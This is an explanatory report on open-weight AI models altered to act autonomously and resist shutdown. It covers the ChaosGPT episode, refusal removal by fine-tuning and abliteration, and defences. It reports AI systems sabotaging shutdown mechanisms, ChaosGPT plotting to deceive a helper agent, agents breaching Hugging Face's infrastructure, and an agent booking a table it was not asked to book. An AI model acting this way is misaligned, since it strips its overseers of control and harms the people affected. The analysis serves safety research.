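# Open-weight AI models modified to act autonomously and resist shutdown

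## What is a shutdown-resistant derivative of an open model?

A shutdown-resistant derivative of an open model is a copy of a publicly released AI model that someone has altered so that it keeps working when people try to stop it. The idea comes up mostly with agents, which are programs in which a language model acts on its own for hours or days instead of answering one question at a time. People have been trying to launch agents that nobody can stop since at least 2023, when someone instructed ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. More recent examples include crypto agents whose makers advertise them as unstoppable. Much of what the makers of such agents describe has little to do with altering a model.

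### Weights, derivatives and harnesses

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. The developer sets the weights through training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped guide, ranks models by how much access the developer gives. With a closed model such as Claude 4 or GPT-5, the weights stay on machines the company controls. Customers send requests and get answers, and the company can refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, anyone can download the file and run it on their own computer or a rented one. The developer can then see little of what people do with the model and cannot take it back.

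Anyone who has a model's weights can change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. A program compares the model's answers with the examples and adjusts the weights until the answers resemble them. The result is a new file, called a derivative. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but people with far less money can fine-tune one. Bengio and colleagues give harmless uses for fine-tuning, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as relatively easy to remove after release. People call a derivative "uncensored" when someone has removed most of its refusals. Removing refusals does not make a model shutdown-resistant, because a model without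 them complies with more requests, including requests to stop.

On its own, a model only turns text into text. To make an agent, someone wraps the model in a harness, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport's critique of how AI companies run such systems, describes a loop in which the harness prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and returns the result to the model. The harness then prompts the model again, so the loop can continue without a person.

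*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, points out that a model can only request that an email be sent; the program that holds the mail account has to send it. Likewise, text in which a model declines to shut down has no effect until the harness acts on it, and the harness is conventional software, which people can stop by conventional means.

### Three places where resistance can lie

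Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. The founding paper, *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, dates from 2015. An agent with almost any goal will do better at it by staying on, so a designer cannot take acceptance of shutdown for granted. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose theorems Perez summarises, showed that agents meeting modest conditions of rationality will often try to stop someone from pressing a shutdown button or, perversely, try to get it pressed, even to their own detriment. This research is mostly about how a well-meaning developer could make an agent corrigible. Someone who wants an unstoppable agent has the presumably easier job of removing corrigibility or making it irrelevant, through the prompt, the weights or the infrastructure.

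The prompt is the text that the harness gives the model at each step, including the agent's goal and standing instructions. Whoever writes it can tell the agent to keep going. This takes no technical skill and works with closed models too, but the instruction lasts only while it is in the prompt, and anyone who can edit the prompt can remove it. Models also don't always follow their prompts. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task even though their instructions explicitly told them to allow the shutdown.

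Resistance to shutdown is in the weights when someone has fine-tuned the model on examples in which an agent keeps going despite requests to stop. Everyone who downloads the derivative then gets that disposition, and it should show up even under a neutral prompt. The phrase "shutdown-resistant derivative" is strictly accurate only in this case.

An agent can also be hard to stop because nobody has the means to stop it, even if its model would comply at once with any request to shut down. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work combining AI and cryptocurrency technology, lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of the combination and treats which of these dangers are realistic as a research question. It also explains the technologies involved. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor that can hide a program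 and its data and supply proof that the program ran unaltered. Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look inside. A blockchain is a record kept jointly by many computers, and it is very hard to take offline. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though other chains have had repeated ones.

If an agent keeps its passwords in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and its money on a blockchain, the person who launched it may have nothing to hand over to the police. But protecting a program from tampering doesn't keep the machine running, and the machine's owner can still turn it off.

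Resistance to shutdown can come from a model's weights, its prompt or the infrastructure it runs on, and none of these depends on the others. A model trained to resist shutdown may still run on a laptop that anyone can close. An obedient model can be hard to shut down if nobody has the keys to the infrastructure running it. Most agents whose makers call them unstoppable rely on the prompt or the infrastructure and leave the weights unchanged.

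### Four ways to stop an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent, from the model through its tools and servers to the electricity supply. The ways to halt an agent can also be grouped into four actions: asking it to stop, killing its process, cutting off its accounts and money, and removing every copy of it.

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it to disregard requests to stop, and installs it with a harness on a server she rents by the month. The agent has an email address, an online marketplace account, and a cryptocurrency wallet that it uses to pay the server's rent. Some weeks later, someone wants to shut it down.

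**Asking** means sending the agent a message and relying on the model to comply. When anyone, including its maker, asks the agent on the rented server to stop, the harness passes the message to the model. Because of the fine-tuning, the model produces its next action as if the message had not come, and the loop continues. If the harness had its own stop command in ordinary code, the message would take effect before reaching the model, and the fine-tuning would not matter. Refusing to stop is not always a defect. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Corrigibility means accepting correction from the people responsible for a system, so an agent that gives way to anybody is not corrigible.

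The hosting company can **kill the process** by shutting down the rented machine. Once the program stops running, the model produces nothing further, and any training to resist shutdown has no effect. The model file is still on the disk, however, and anyone with access can start it again there or elsewhere, so a host that wants to stop the model permanently also has to prevent a restart.

The host also has to know which machine to shut down. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Evidently, a victim can block an attack well before anyone can shut down the attacker.

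**Cutting off accounts and money** does not require access to the machine. The email provider can close the mailbox and the marketplace can suspend the account, and each closure takes away something the agent could do. But as Perez notes, the program may retry, substitute another tool or take a different route, and messages already sent can't be recalled. Cutting off money is more decisive, because the server is shut off when its rent goes unpaid. The wallet makes this harder because no bank can freeze its balance, though the hosting company can still refuse the agent's business. An agent built on a closed model also needs an account to reach the model, and that account can be closed. Running a downloaded copy removes this weakness, which gives open weights a real advantage for a person who wants an agent to last, whether or not the model has been trained to resist shutdown.

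**Removing every copy** is the most thorough way to shut down a derivative, but the least feasible for an open model. Wiping the host's disk eliminates the derivative if the launcher kept no backup and shared the file with no one, and if the agent has not set itself up on another machine (whether current models can do that has to be tested). Even then, the underlying model remains, and anyone with similar examples could use it to make the derivative again. Bengio and colleagues observe that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a significant barrier to casual users, but that a motivated person can find a copy that somebody else has kept.

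SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model and its derivatives, but only those under the developer's control. It would not have covered a derivative that someone else runs on a rented server.

Fine-tuning the model to ignore shutdown requests therefore made only those requests ineffective. But someone could also train a model to prepare for a shutdown, for instance by arranging for a copy elsewhere, which could make killing its process or closing its account less effective. Whether this worked would depend on the model's skill and on what the harness and the outside world let it do, neither of which comes from training it to be willing to resist.

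### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps cause. Loss of control is a situation in which no person can reliably stop or correct an AI system. Policy documents tend to classify them separately. Bengio and colleagues put cyberattacks and fraud under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside the everyday unreliability of AI systems. Unlike misuse, which typically starts with a person's bad aims, loss of control typically starts with a system whose behaviour nobody intended.

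An agent that someone launches on purpose to be uncontrollable does not respect this filing system. Suppose the woman with the rented server uses her agent to hurt people. As long as she keeps the password, the agent is a tool and the case is plain misuse: the police who arrest her can have her switch it off. If she destroys the password, and the host cannot find or stop the machine, the harm she intended goes on in a system that nobody can reliably halt, herself included. Both definitions now apply. (Had she meant no harm, and acted from a belief that AI systems ought to be free, it would be loss of control without misuse.)

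Not every definition of loss of control covers her case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an operator who can no longer prevent, constrain or revert "undesired and unintended outcomes", but she intends the outcome. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US bill that the institute cites, covers systems that pursue goals other than their designers', which her agent does not do. It also covers systems that subvert shutdown mechanisms, which her agent might do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Perez quotes it, defines loss of control only by its result, "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

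Research has mostly followed the narrower reading. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a system may oppose human oversight because it was designed to, but limit their review of 19 studies to unintentional opposition. They judge loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength of the evidence and not a probability. They give this rating largely because the experiments took place in artificial settings that may not resemble real use.

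Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the system must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them against human control, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. There is less doubt about the last two when someone deliberately sets out to launch an uncontrollable agent. That person can try to supply the propensity through a prompt or fine-tuning, and much of the opportunity by providing a server, accounts and money, but the capabilities have to come from the model.

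The importance of such agents depends on two questions. One is how much risk they add. Anyone able to launch an uncontrollable agent could also use the same model directly and keep control of it, so the uncontrollable agent adds only the harm that a controlled one would not have done. This comparison is a version of what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, which is how much releasing a model increases the danger to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

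The other question is how capable an uncontrollable agent must be before it becomes dangerous. Stix and colleagues, as summarised by Uuk and colleagues, grade loss of control by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" is low on both counts, "bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. An agent that nobody could switch off but that only posted on social media would be persistent without being severe, and none of these categories covers that combination. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts disagree about what combination or level of capabilities a system would need to go from there to severe loss of control. Closed models are likely to reach that level first, but downloadable models may not be far behind. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year in February 2026.

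## What did ChaosGPT do in 2023, and why did it fail?

On 5 April 2023 a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video of an AI agent instructed to destroy humanity. The video had over 119,000 views within a week, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture. An anonymous programmer had made the agent by giving a free program called Auto-GPT malicious goals and letting it run. The agent searched the web for nuclear weapons, failed to recruit a helper and posted on Twitter.

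### Auto-GPT and continuous mode

Auto-GPT was one of the first widely used harnesses. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company called Significant Gravitas, released it on 30 March 2023, six days before the video. Its users mostly wanted help with tasks like market research and software. They gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program then worked toward those goals on its own. ChaosGPT's role was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Its five goals were to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and become immortal.

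The project's documentation, published under the later spelling AutoGPT, describes a loop like the one in Newport's account. At each step the model writes down its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan, and picks a command for the harness to carry out. In an early ChaosGPT round quoted by Futurism, the plan was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results, and work the weapons into a long-term strategy. The criticism was that the agent would need help from other GPT agents. The criticism is meant to catch mistakes, but the same model writes both it and the plan, and in this round the model's criticism left out that writing an article was an odd step towards ending humanity.

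Auto-GPT normally waited for the user to approve each action, or a batch of actions in advance. ChaosGPT's author turned on continuous mode, which removed this approval step. The instructions for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* advised against using the mode and called it "potentially dangerous", because the agent might run forever or do things the user would never have authorised.

Continuous mode let ChaosGPT act without human approval, but users could still stop it with the usual Ctrl+C, as the developers' instructions explained. The model could also end the run itself. The technical newsletter sudoapps pointed out that one of the available commands declared the task complete, which closed the program in continuous mode. Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* made the agent sound harder to stop than it was by taking continuous mode to mean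 that ChaosGPT would not stop until it achieved its goals. The nearest thing ChaosGPT had to shutdown resistance was the goal of immortality in its prompt, and neither Vice nor The Decoder describes the agent doing anything to avoid being switched off.

### What the agent did

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) gives the fullest account of the first video. The agent searched for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then tweeted about the bomb, explaining in its written "thoughts" that this would attract followers interested in destructive weapons.

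ChaosGPT later started a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. The second agent answered that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT drew up a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When that didn't work, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself. At the time of Vice's report, its only results outside the program were two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

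In a second video, released within days, the model ranked its goals by how achievable they were and settled on controlling humanity through manipulation. It planned to read and answer replies to its tweets and to research manipulation techniques. In one output, it wrote about concealing its true intentions on Twitter, but the account tweeted that the masses are easily swayed, with the hashtag "#Control". The account had about 2,600 followers by then. On 9 April, according to Know Your Meme, the account began trying to recruit internet personalities.

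It is unclear how the project ended, though its creator may have lost interest. In *ChaosGPT*, a discussion thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user said that Twitter had banned the account, and another wondered whether the agent was still running. Both were members of the public, and OpenAI did not confirm either remark.

### Which model it used

ChaosGPT used OpenAI's existing models, although people often describe it as an AI model of its own. Eliaçık (2023), in *Meet ChaosGPT*, introduced it as "the evil cousin of ChatGPT". Its author didn't train a model, but sent prompts over the internet to the same models that were answering other customers' ordinary questions at the time, and ChaosGPT differed from those other uses in the text of its prompt.

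ChaosGPT was also not derived from an open-weight model. People could easily assume it was, because its harness, Auto-GPT, was open source and Vice presented the video as a look at the state of "open-source AI". But the model's weights stayed on OpenAI's machines. The description under the first video said that the agent used OpenAI's official API, the paid service through which programs send requests to the company's models.

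Sources disagree about whether the model was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The Decoder reported that it was GPT-3.5, while *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) implies that it was GPT-4. Both could be partly right, because Auto-GPT could use the two models together. Significant Gravitas's instructions from mid-April 2023 assign text generation to GPT-4 and file summaries to GPT-3.5, and include a setting for people without access to GPT-4. A Packt handbook describes almost the opposite division, with GPT-3.5 running the loop of thoughts and GPT-4 writing code or summarising websites. A later Auto-GPT release note describes GPT-4 as choosing the commands "once again", so the arrangement had evidently changed over time.

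None of this shows which settings ChaosGPT's author chose or whether the author had access to GPT-4. The helper would have run on GPT-3.5 under any of these arrangements, so its use of that model doesn't settle the question. Either way, ChaosGPT depended on a closed model, because OpenAI controlled both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Why it failed

ChaosGPT failed partly because it ran in a loop. Each step started from the text of earlier steps, so a poor decision influenced the next one. A model that chooses well 95% of the time and never recovers from a bad choice would get through 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time.

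Agents do sometimes recover from failed steps. In The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, the computer science student Clayton O'Dell describes asking Auto-GPT to find a restaurant in Lyon. When its searches didn't find enough, the agent changed its code and tried a different search engine. It also booked a table, which he had not asked for. But other users watched Auto-GPT repeat the same subtask endlessly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, attributed such failures to the limited amount of text the model could take in at once.

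ChaosGPT drifted rather than getting stuck. Its search for weapons led it to tweet about one, and that tweet led it to campaign for more followers. Each step made some sense given the one before, but none brought the agent closer to hurting anyone.

The agent also couldn't act effectively on its plans, partly because of its limited tools and partly because it lacked skill. It had no weapons and no obvious way to get any, and it wrote in one output that destroying humanity might take more power and resources than it had. But according to Futurism, it could browse the web, read and write files, talk to other GPT agents and run code. A skilled hacker can do a great deal of damage with a browser and the ability to run code, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes ChaosGPT as unable to make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

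Refusals played a limited part in ChaosGPT's failure. OpenAI trains its models to turn down harmful requests, and the second agent did turn one down, which left ChaosGPT without a helper but did not prevent the attempt. The model in the main loop accepted the role it had been given, though The Decoder noted that it planned to manipulate people only within the law. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters", which suggests more effort than Vice's account, in which the user asked and the AI complied.

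Auto-GPT needed a paid OpenAI account, so OpenAI could have stopped the agent by closing that account if it had become dangerous. Every step of the loop also cost money. GPT-4's cheapest rate was about three cents for roughly every 750 words the model read and twice that for what it wrote. O'Dell observed that an agent would continue until it finished its task or used up the money, unless someone told it to stop. There is no sign that OpenAI ever closed ChaosGPT's account, so the agent's dependence on OpenAI probably didn't cause its failure.

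### What the episode is evidence of

The ChaosGPT video appeared six days after Auto-GPT's release, which is good evidence that someone will try to launch a destructive agent as soon as the tools exist. The attempt took very little work because Richards had already written the harness and OpenAI had trained the model.

It is less clear whether ChaosGPT's creator wanted it to succeed. Futurism noted that the agent followed only OpenAI's account on Twitter, and several people on OpenAI's forum took it for a joke, partly because it kept publishing its secret reasoning. But a joke of this kind would be no safer than a sincere attempt if the agent were capable enough to carry out its instructions.

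Nothing ChaosGPT did came close to causing a disaster, so it gives no evidence that such attempts are dangerous. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls it "merely a warning" and a glimpse of what more advanced rogue AIs could do, but that warning has to be based on the progress of AI in general. Vice's conclusion that "we do not currently have much to fear" was about the tools of April 2023, and the failure of an agent built on those tools is little evidence about how one built on today's would perform.

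### Later imitations

Researchers produced the closest thing to a successor to ChaosGPT. *RogueGPT* (2024) presents a customised version of ChatGPT, described in the subtitle as a "Rogue AI in 158 Words". The researchers gave the model an ethical framework they called Egoistical Utilitarianism, then asked it to imagine that humans would shut it down in two months and that exterminating humanity was the only way to survive. The model chose its own survival and wrote a detailed plan.

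RogueGPT's plan is weaker evidence of a dangerous disposition than it sounds, because the researchers had supplied both the selfish ethics and the premise that extermination was the only way out. RogueGPT also only wrote a plan, whereas ChaosGPT had posted tweets. Like ChaosGPT, it depended on a closed model.

Harnesses have since become ordinary software. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an agent that published an attack on the blog's author, harming a real person in a way that ChaosGPT's tweets never did. The agent's operator later came forward. The author could not be sure how much the operator had steered it, but argued that personalised harassment had become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way.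 Nobody seems to have intended this agent as an imitation of ChaosGPT.

No imitation of ChaosGPT built on open weights appears to have attracted public attention, although people could have attempted one almost from the start. Sudoapps noted that BabyAGI, a simpler harness popular at the same time as Auto-GPT, already worked with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. People may not have bothered because the smaller models they could run at home were, according to Packt's handbook, unstable or unable to take in enough text to be useful in an agent.

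Open models have improved greatly since 2023, and people now share versions with the refusals removed on ordinary sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports. Someone could be secretly running a new ChaosGPT at home. They would have no OpenAI account to lose, and a helper agent running on the same model would be much less likely to answer that it was focused on peace. They would still need a model capable of more than searching the web and tweeting.

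## How are refusals removed from released models, and can that be prevented?

Developers train a chat model to refuse some requests after a much longer stage of training in which it learns most of what it knows. Anyone with the weights can undo this later training, and nobody has found a reliable way to prevent that. The modified model refuses far less, but it has no stronger tendency than the original to keep itself running.

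### Three ways to remove refusals

One way to remove refusals is to fine-tune the model on ordinary questions and answers, with every refusal deleted. The model learns to answer whatever it is asked. The WizardLM-Uncensored and Dolphin models were made this way. The method requires a suitable set of examples, computing time and some skill. The examples also shape the model's tone and habits, so the modified model may differ from the original in more than its refusals.

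Another way to remove refusals is to fine-tune the model on examples of answers that comply with harmful requests the original would refuse. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a person can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, while training it for a harmless purpose. Someone who fine-tunes an open model to make it a better agent may therefore remove some of its refusals without noticing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can add harmful abilities as well as remove safeguards.

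The most common method on Hugging Face today, called abliteration, needs no fine-tuning. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The average point for harmful requests is some distance from the average point for harmless ones, and the line from the harmless average to the harmful one gives a direction. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this direction controls refusal in 13 chat models. Adding it to a model's internal state made the model refuse, and removing it made refusals mostly disappear. Editing the model's weights makes the removal permanent.

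Researchers disagree about whether refusal lies along a single direction. Some have found several, while others have found that different directions have nearly the same effect. The question now matters less to people who want to remove refusals, because the newest tools search for small changes to the weights that make the model treat harmful requests more like harmless ones, instead of looking for a direction.

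Abliteration also requires only a few hundred sample requests and one graphics processor, and since November 2025 a free program called Heretic has automated it. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that Financial Times journalists used Heretic on Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Figures in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of who makes these derivatives, suggest that people find Heretic easier than fine-tuning. Between 69% and 75% of those who used fine-tuning published only one model, compared with 49% of Heretic's users.

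Removal is often incomplete. An earlier survey cited by 10a Labs found that uncensored models complied with about 74% of unsafe requests and refused or failed the rest. Young tested whether newer models keep their refusals better, using five pairs of older and newer releases. He gave each tool the same limited number of attempts and counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused. With methods that remove a direction, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. With the newest method, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Only one of the increases, in the OLMo models with the direction-based methods, clearly exceeded the variation between runs. Someone who made more attempts than Young's budget allowed could presumably remove more of the refusals.

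### What the model loses

Models seem to lose little general knowledge through abliteration. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. Five scored within a percentage point of their original versions after the refusal direction was removed. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%.

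This test is undemanding, because the models answered each question with a single letter. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) also uses school maths problems, which take several steps, so a slight disturbance early on can make the final answer wrong. An agent's work has the same structure and many more steps. A derivative that does well on MMLU could therefore still be a worse agent than its original. Young adds that the usual measure for limiting the damage did not keep the loss of ability within bounds. That measure covers only how the edit changes the very beginning of the model's answers.

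Removing refusals also does not add any skill. In one experiment that Young cites, removing a direction raised a model's compliance rate on unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, programming models agreed to plant security flaws in code, but their size limited how often they succeeded. ChaosGPT failed mostly because it could not carry out its plans, and an abliterated version of the same model would have failed the same way.

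### How many there are, and how soon they appear

Estimates of the number of uncensored models range from a few thousand to almost 30,000, largely because they count different things. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that other people had made to run on ordinary computers. An AI model sorted the models, and no person checked its accuracy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already counted more than 11,000 by August 2025, by tracing which models on sites like Hugging Face were derived from others.

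More recent figures are higher. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. By late September, the site hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertised as uncensored, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The number of distinct, working derivatives is smaller, perhaps much smaller, because one model can fill several repositories and some models may be less uncensored than advertised.

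Still, production has clearly sped up. 10a Labs put the rate at about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards. Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, made up 1% of the models being modified at the start of 2024 and now make up about half.

Downloads are harder to measure. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make over 3,500 models and had downloaded them 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 each. If his own figures are right, Heretic models were downloaded roughly two million times a month in their first six months. Casper and colleagues report over three million downloads a month for a single official model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Many people therefore download uncensored models, but most people who download open models probably choose the developer's unmodified versions.

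An uncensored version typically follows a release within days, so anyone who plans to launch an agent on a new open model can expect to find one ready-made. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit whose research CBS News reported in October 2026, found abliterated versions of popular models online less than three days after release, and within a day for one Alibaba model. Weidmann says he needed 90 minutes to uncensor Google's Gemma 4. Uncensored versions are also available commercially. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a Californian startup called Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards on 31 August 2026, the same month that the Chinese company Z.ai released the original.

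### Uncensored models inside agents

A refusal can interrupt an agent's work at any step, so an agent whose model never refuses would be useful to a person with harmful aims. Such a model could have broad access through an agent like OpenClaw, an open-source project that spread quickly in early 2026 and by May was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes agents of this type as having access to the user's files, email, calendar and online accounts. They can also extend themselves by installing add-ons or rewriting their own code.

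The harness provides only part of an agent's protection against harmful instructions. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that the risk depends on both the model and the harness, and that changing the model under the same harness could markedly change the risk. The model's refusals affect which malicious requests it catches, and the harness determines what the agent can do with the ones the model misses. With an uncensored model, only the harness's limits remain, and the person who launches the agent sets them.

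There is little evidence that people combine uncensored models with agent software. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were chatbots and 16% were cybersecurity tools. It classed a quarter of the programs as openly malicious, built for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The Dolphin models powered 30%, mainly because Ollama, a popular service for running models at home, offers them by default. But 10a Labs does not say how many of the programs act in a loop as agents, and none of its case studies involves OpenClaw. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes uncensored models being used to power criminal services, which may run without an agent.

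In one case study, a single GitHub user built two hacking tools on a Dolphin model, making them malicious through prompts and the tools around the model without further changing its weights. Someone who wanted a destructive agent could do the same by taking an existing uncensored model and putting the aims in the prompt.

Some people pay to use uncensored models hosted by a company. Venice.ai, an online AI service, commissioned a version of Dolphin that reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests, and it charges for access by the amount of text. A company that runs such a service can cut off an agent that relies on it, just as OpenAI could have cut off ChaosGPT.

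### Would an uncensored model still stop when told?

An abliterated model would probably still stop when asked. Abliteration works on the difference between requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. A request to stop isn't harmful, so the edit gives the model no obvious reason to ignore it. The edit doesn't give the model a goal either. An agent built on an abliterated model gets its goal from the prompt, as ChaosGPT did, and that goal can be an ordinary task such as market research.

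*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested ordinary Qwen3 models on 76 written scenarios about topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying themselves and escaping monitoring. Each scenario included a short instruction that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task or told it to be open and accept being overridden. An AI judge labelled the answers. The larger chat model proposed or endorsed behaviour like avoiding shutdown in about 82% of its answers under the first instruction and about 3% under the second.

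Refusals account for only part of that drop. When instructed to accept being overridden, the model refused about 20% of the scenarios outright and did the task without resisting in about 77%. An abliterated version would presumably lose the refusals, but most of the good behaviour came from following the instruction, which abliteration is not meant to affect.

Hoscilowicz also tested base models, which have had no training in following instructions and refuse almost nothing. They responded less to the instruction than the chat models did, but it still had a large effect, cutting the larger base model's rate from 60% to 25%. A model that refuses almost nothing can evidently still give way when told to.

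Abliteration may well remove a small protection against a bad owner. The larger chat model refused about 13% of the time when the instruction encouraged it to keep going. A derivative without those refusals would more dependably follow its owner's instruction to resist shutdown, as long as the instruction stayed in the prompt. The models in this experiment only wrote answers, so it is uncertain how well the percentages would apply to a running agent. Making a model resist shutdown regardless of its prompt would require separate training.

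### Making refusals harder to remove

Researchers have tried to train models whose refusals survive abliteration. Some methods suppress the refusal direction during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. In Young's review of this research, one such method cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, and another cut success by about 95%. Other methods teach the model to write longer refusals, which spread the signal over more of the text. These models lost at most 10% of their refusals to abliteration, while ordinary models lost 70–80%. A third set of methods plants false directions for the tools to find, which cut one attack's success rate from 88.7% to 18%.

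These defences did well against the attack the researchers had in mind, but most of them assume that the attacker will look for a direction, and they may not work against tools that no longer do.

Tamper-resistant training is a defence against fine-tuning. Hoscilowicz explains that the developer tries to prepare the model so that a little further training either fails to change its behaviour as intended or ruins its general abilities. Attackers can still use other methods, such as abliteration. Young cites a test on Llama-3.1-8B in which abliteration succeeded 79–98% of the time against defences designed for fine-tuning, compared with 99% against no defence. He also warns that claims of durability are easily overstated, since a small change to the attack can reverse them.

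Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make the work burdensome. One person can do that work and upload the result, so the burden deters less misuse than it would if every user had to do the work themselves. 10a Labs found that each original uncensored model led to an average of 2.4 compressed copies. A defence that stops nineteen attackers in twenty may delay an uncensored version by a few days without making it any rarer in the end.

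Some proposals would prevent people from editing the weights. A developer could in principle distribute a model in encrypted form, so that people can run it on their own machines but not alter it. Hoscilowicz notes that running large models this way is still far too slow. He considers withholding the weights the only widely used way to keep a model easy for its developers to correct and hard for others to corrupt.

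### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also filter hazardous material out of the text a model first trains on, to try to leave it with little dangerous knowledge to share if its refusals are removed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this with a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The filter greatly reduced the model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, though it also removed many harmless documents.

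Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, regard filtering training data as a more durable safeguard than refusals when the filter covers an entire field of science or engineering. Abliteration removes a model's refusals, but it cannot add knowledge the model never learned. To restore that knowledge, an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

However, Casper and colleagues cite a test by Wallace and colleagues in which one form of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and they suspect that success depends on the details. They also call it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. This gap is especially serious for agents, because breaking into computers is the skill that would most help an agent survive attempts to shut it down. An agent with a web browser may also be able to look up some of the information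 that was filtered out.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer cannot control what people do to an open model, but it can try the worst modification itself before publishing the weights. In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer's staff train the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, then measure what it can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025 and then released the model, so it evidently judged the risk acceptable.

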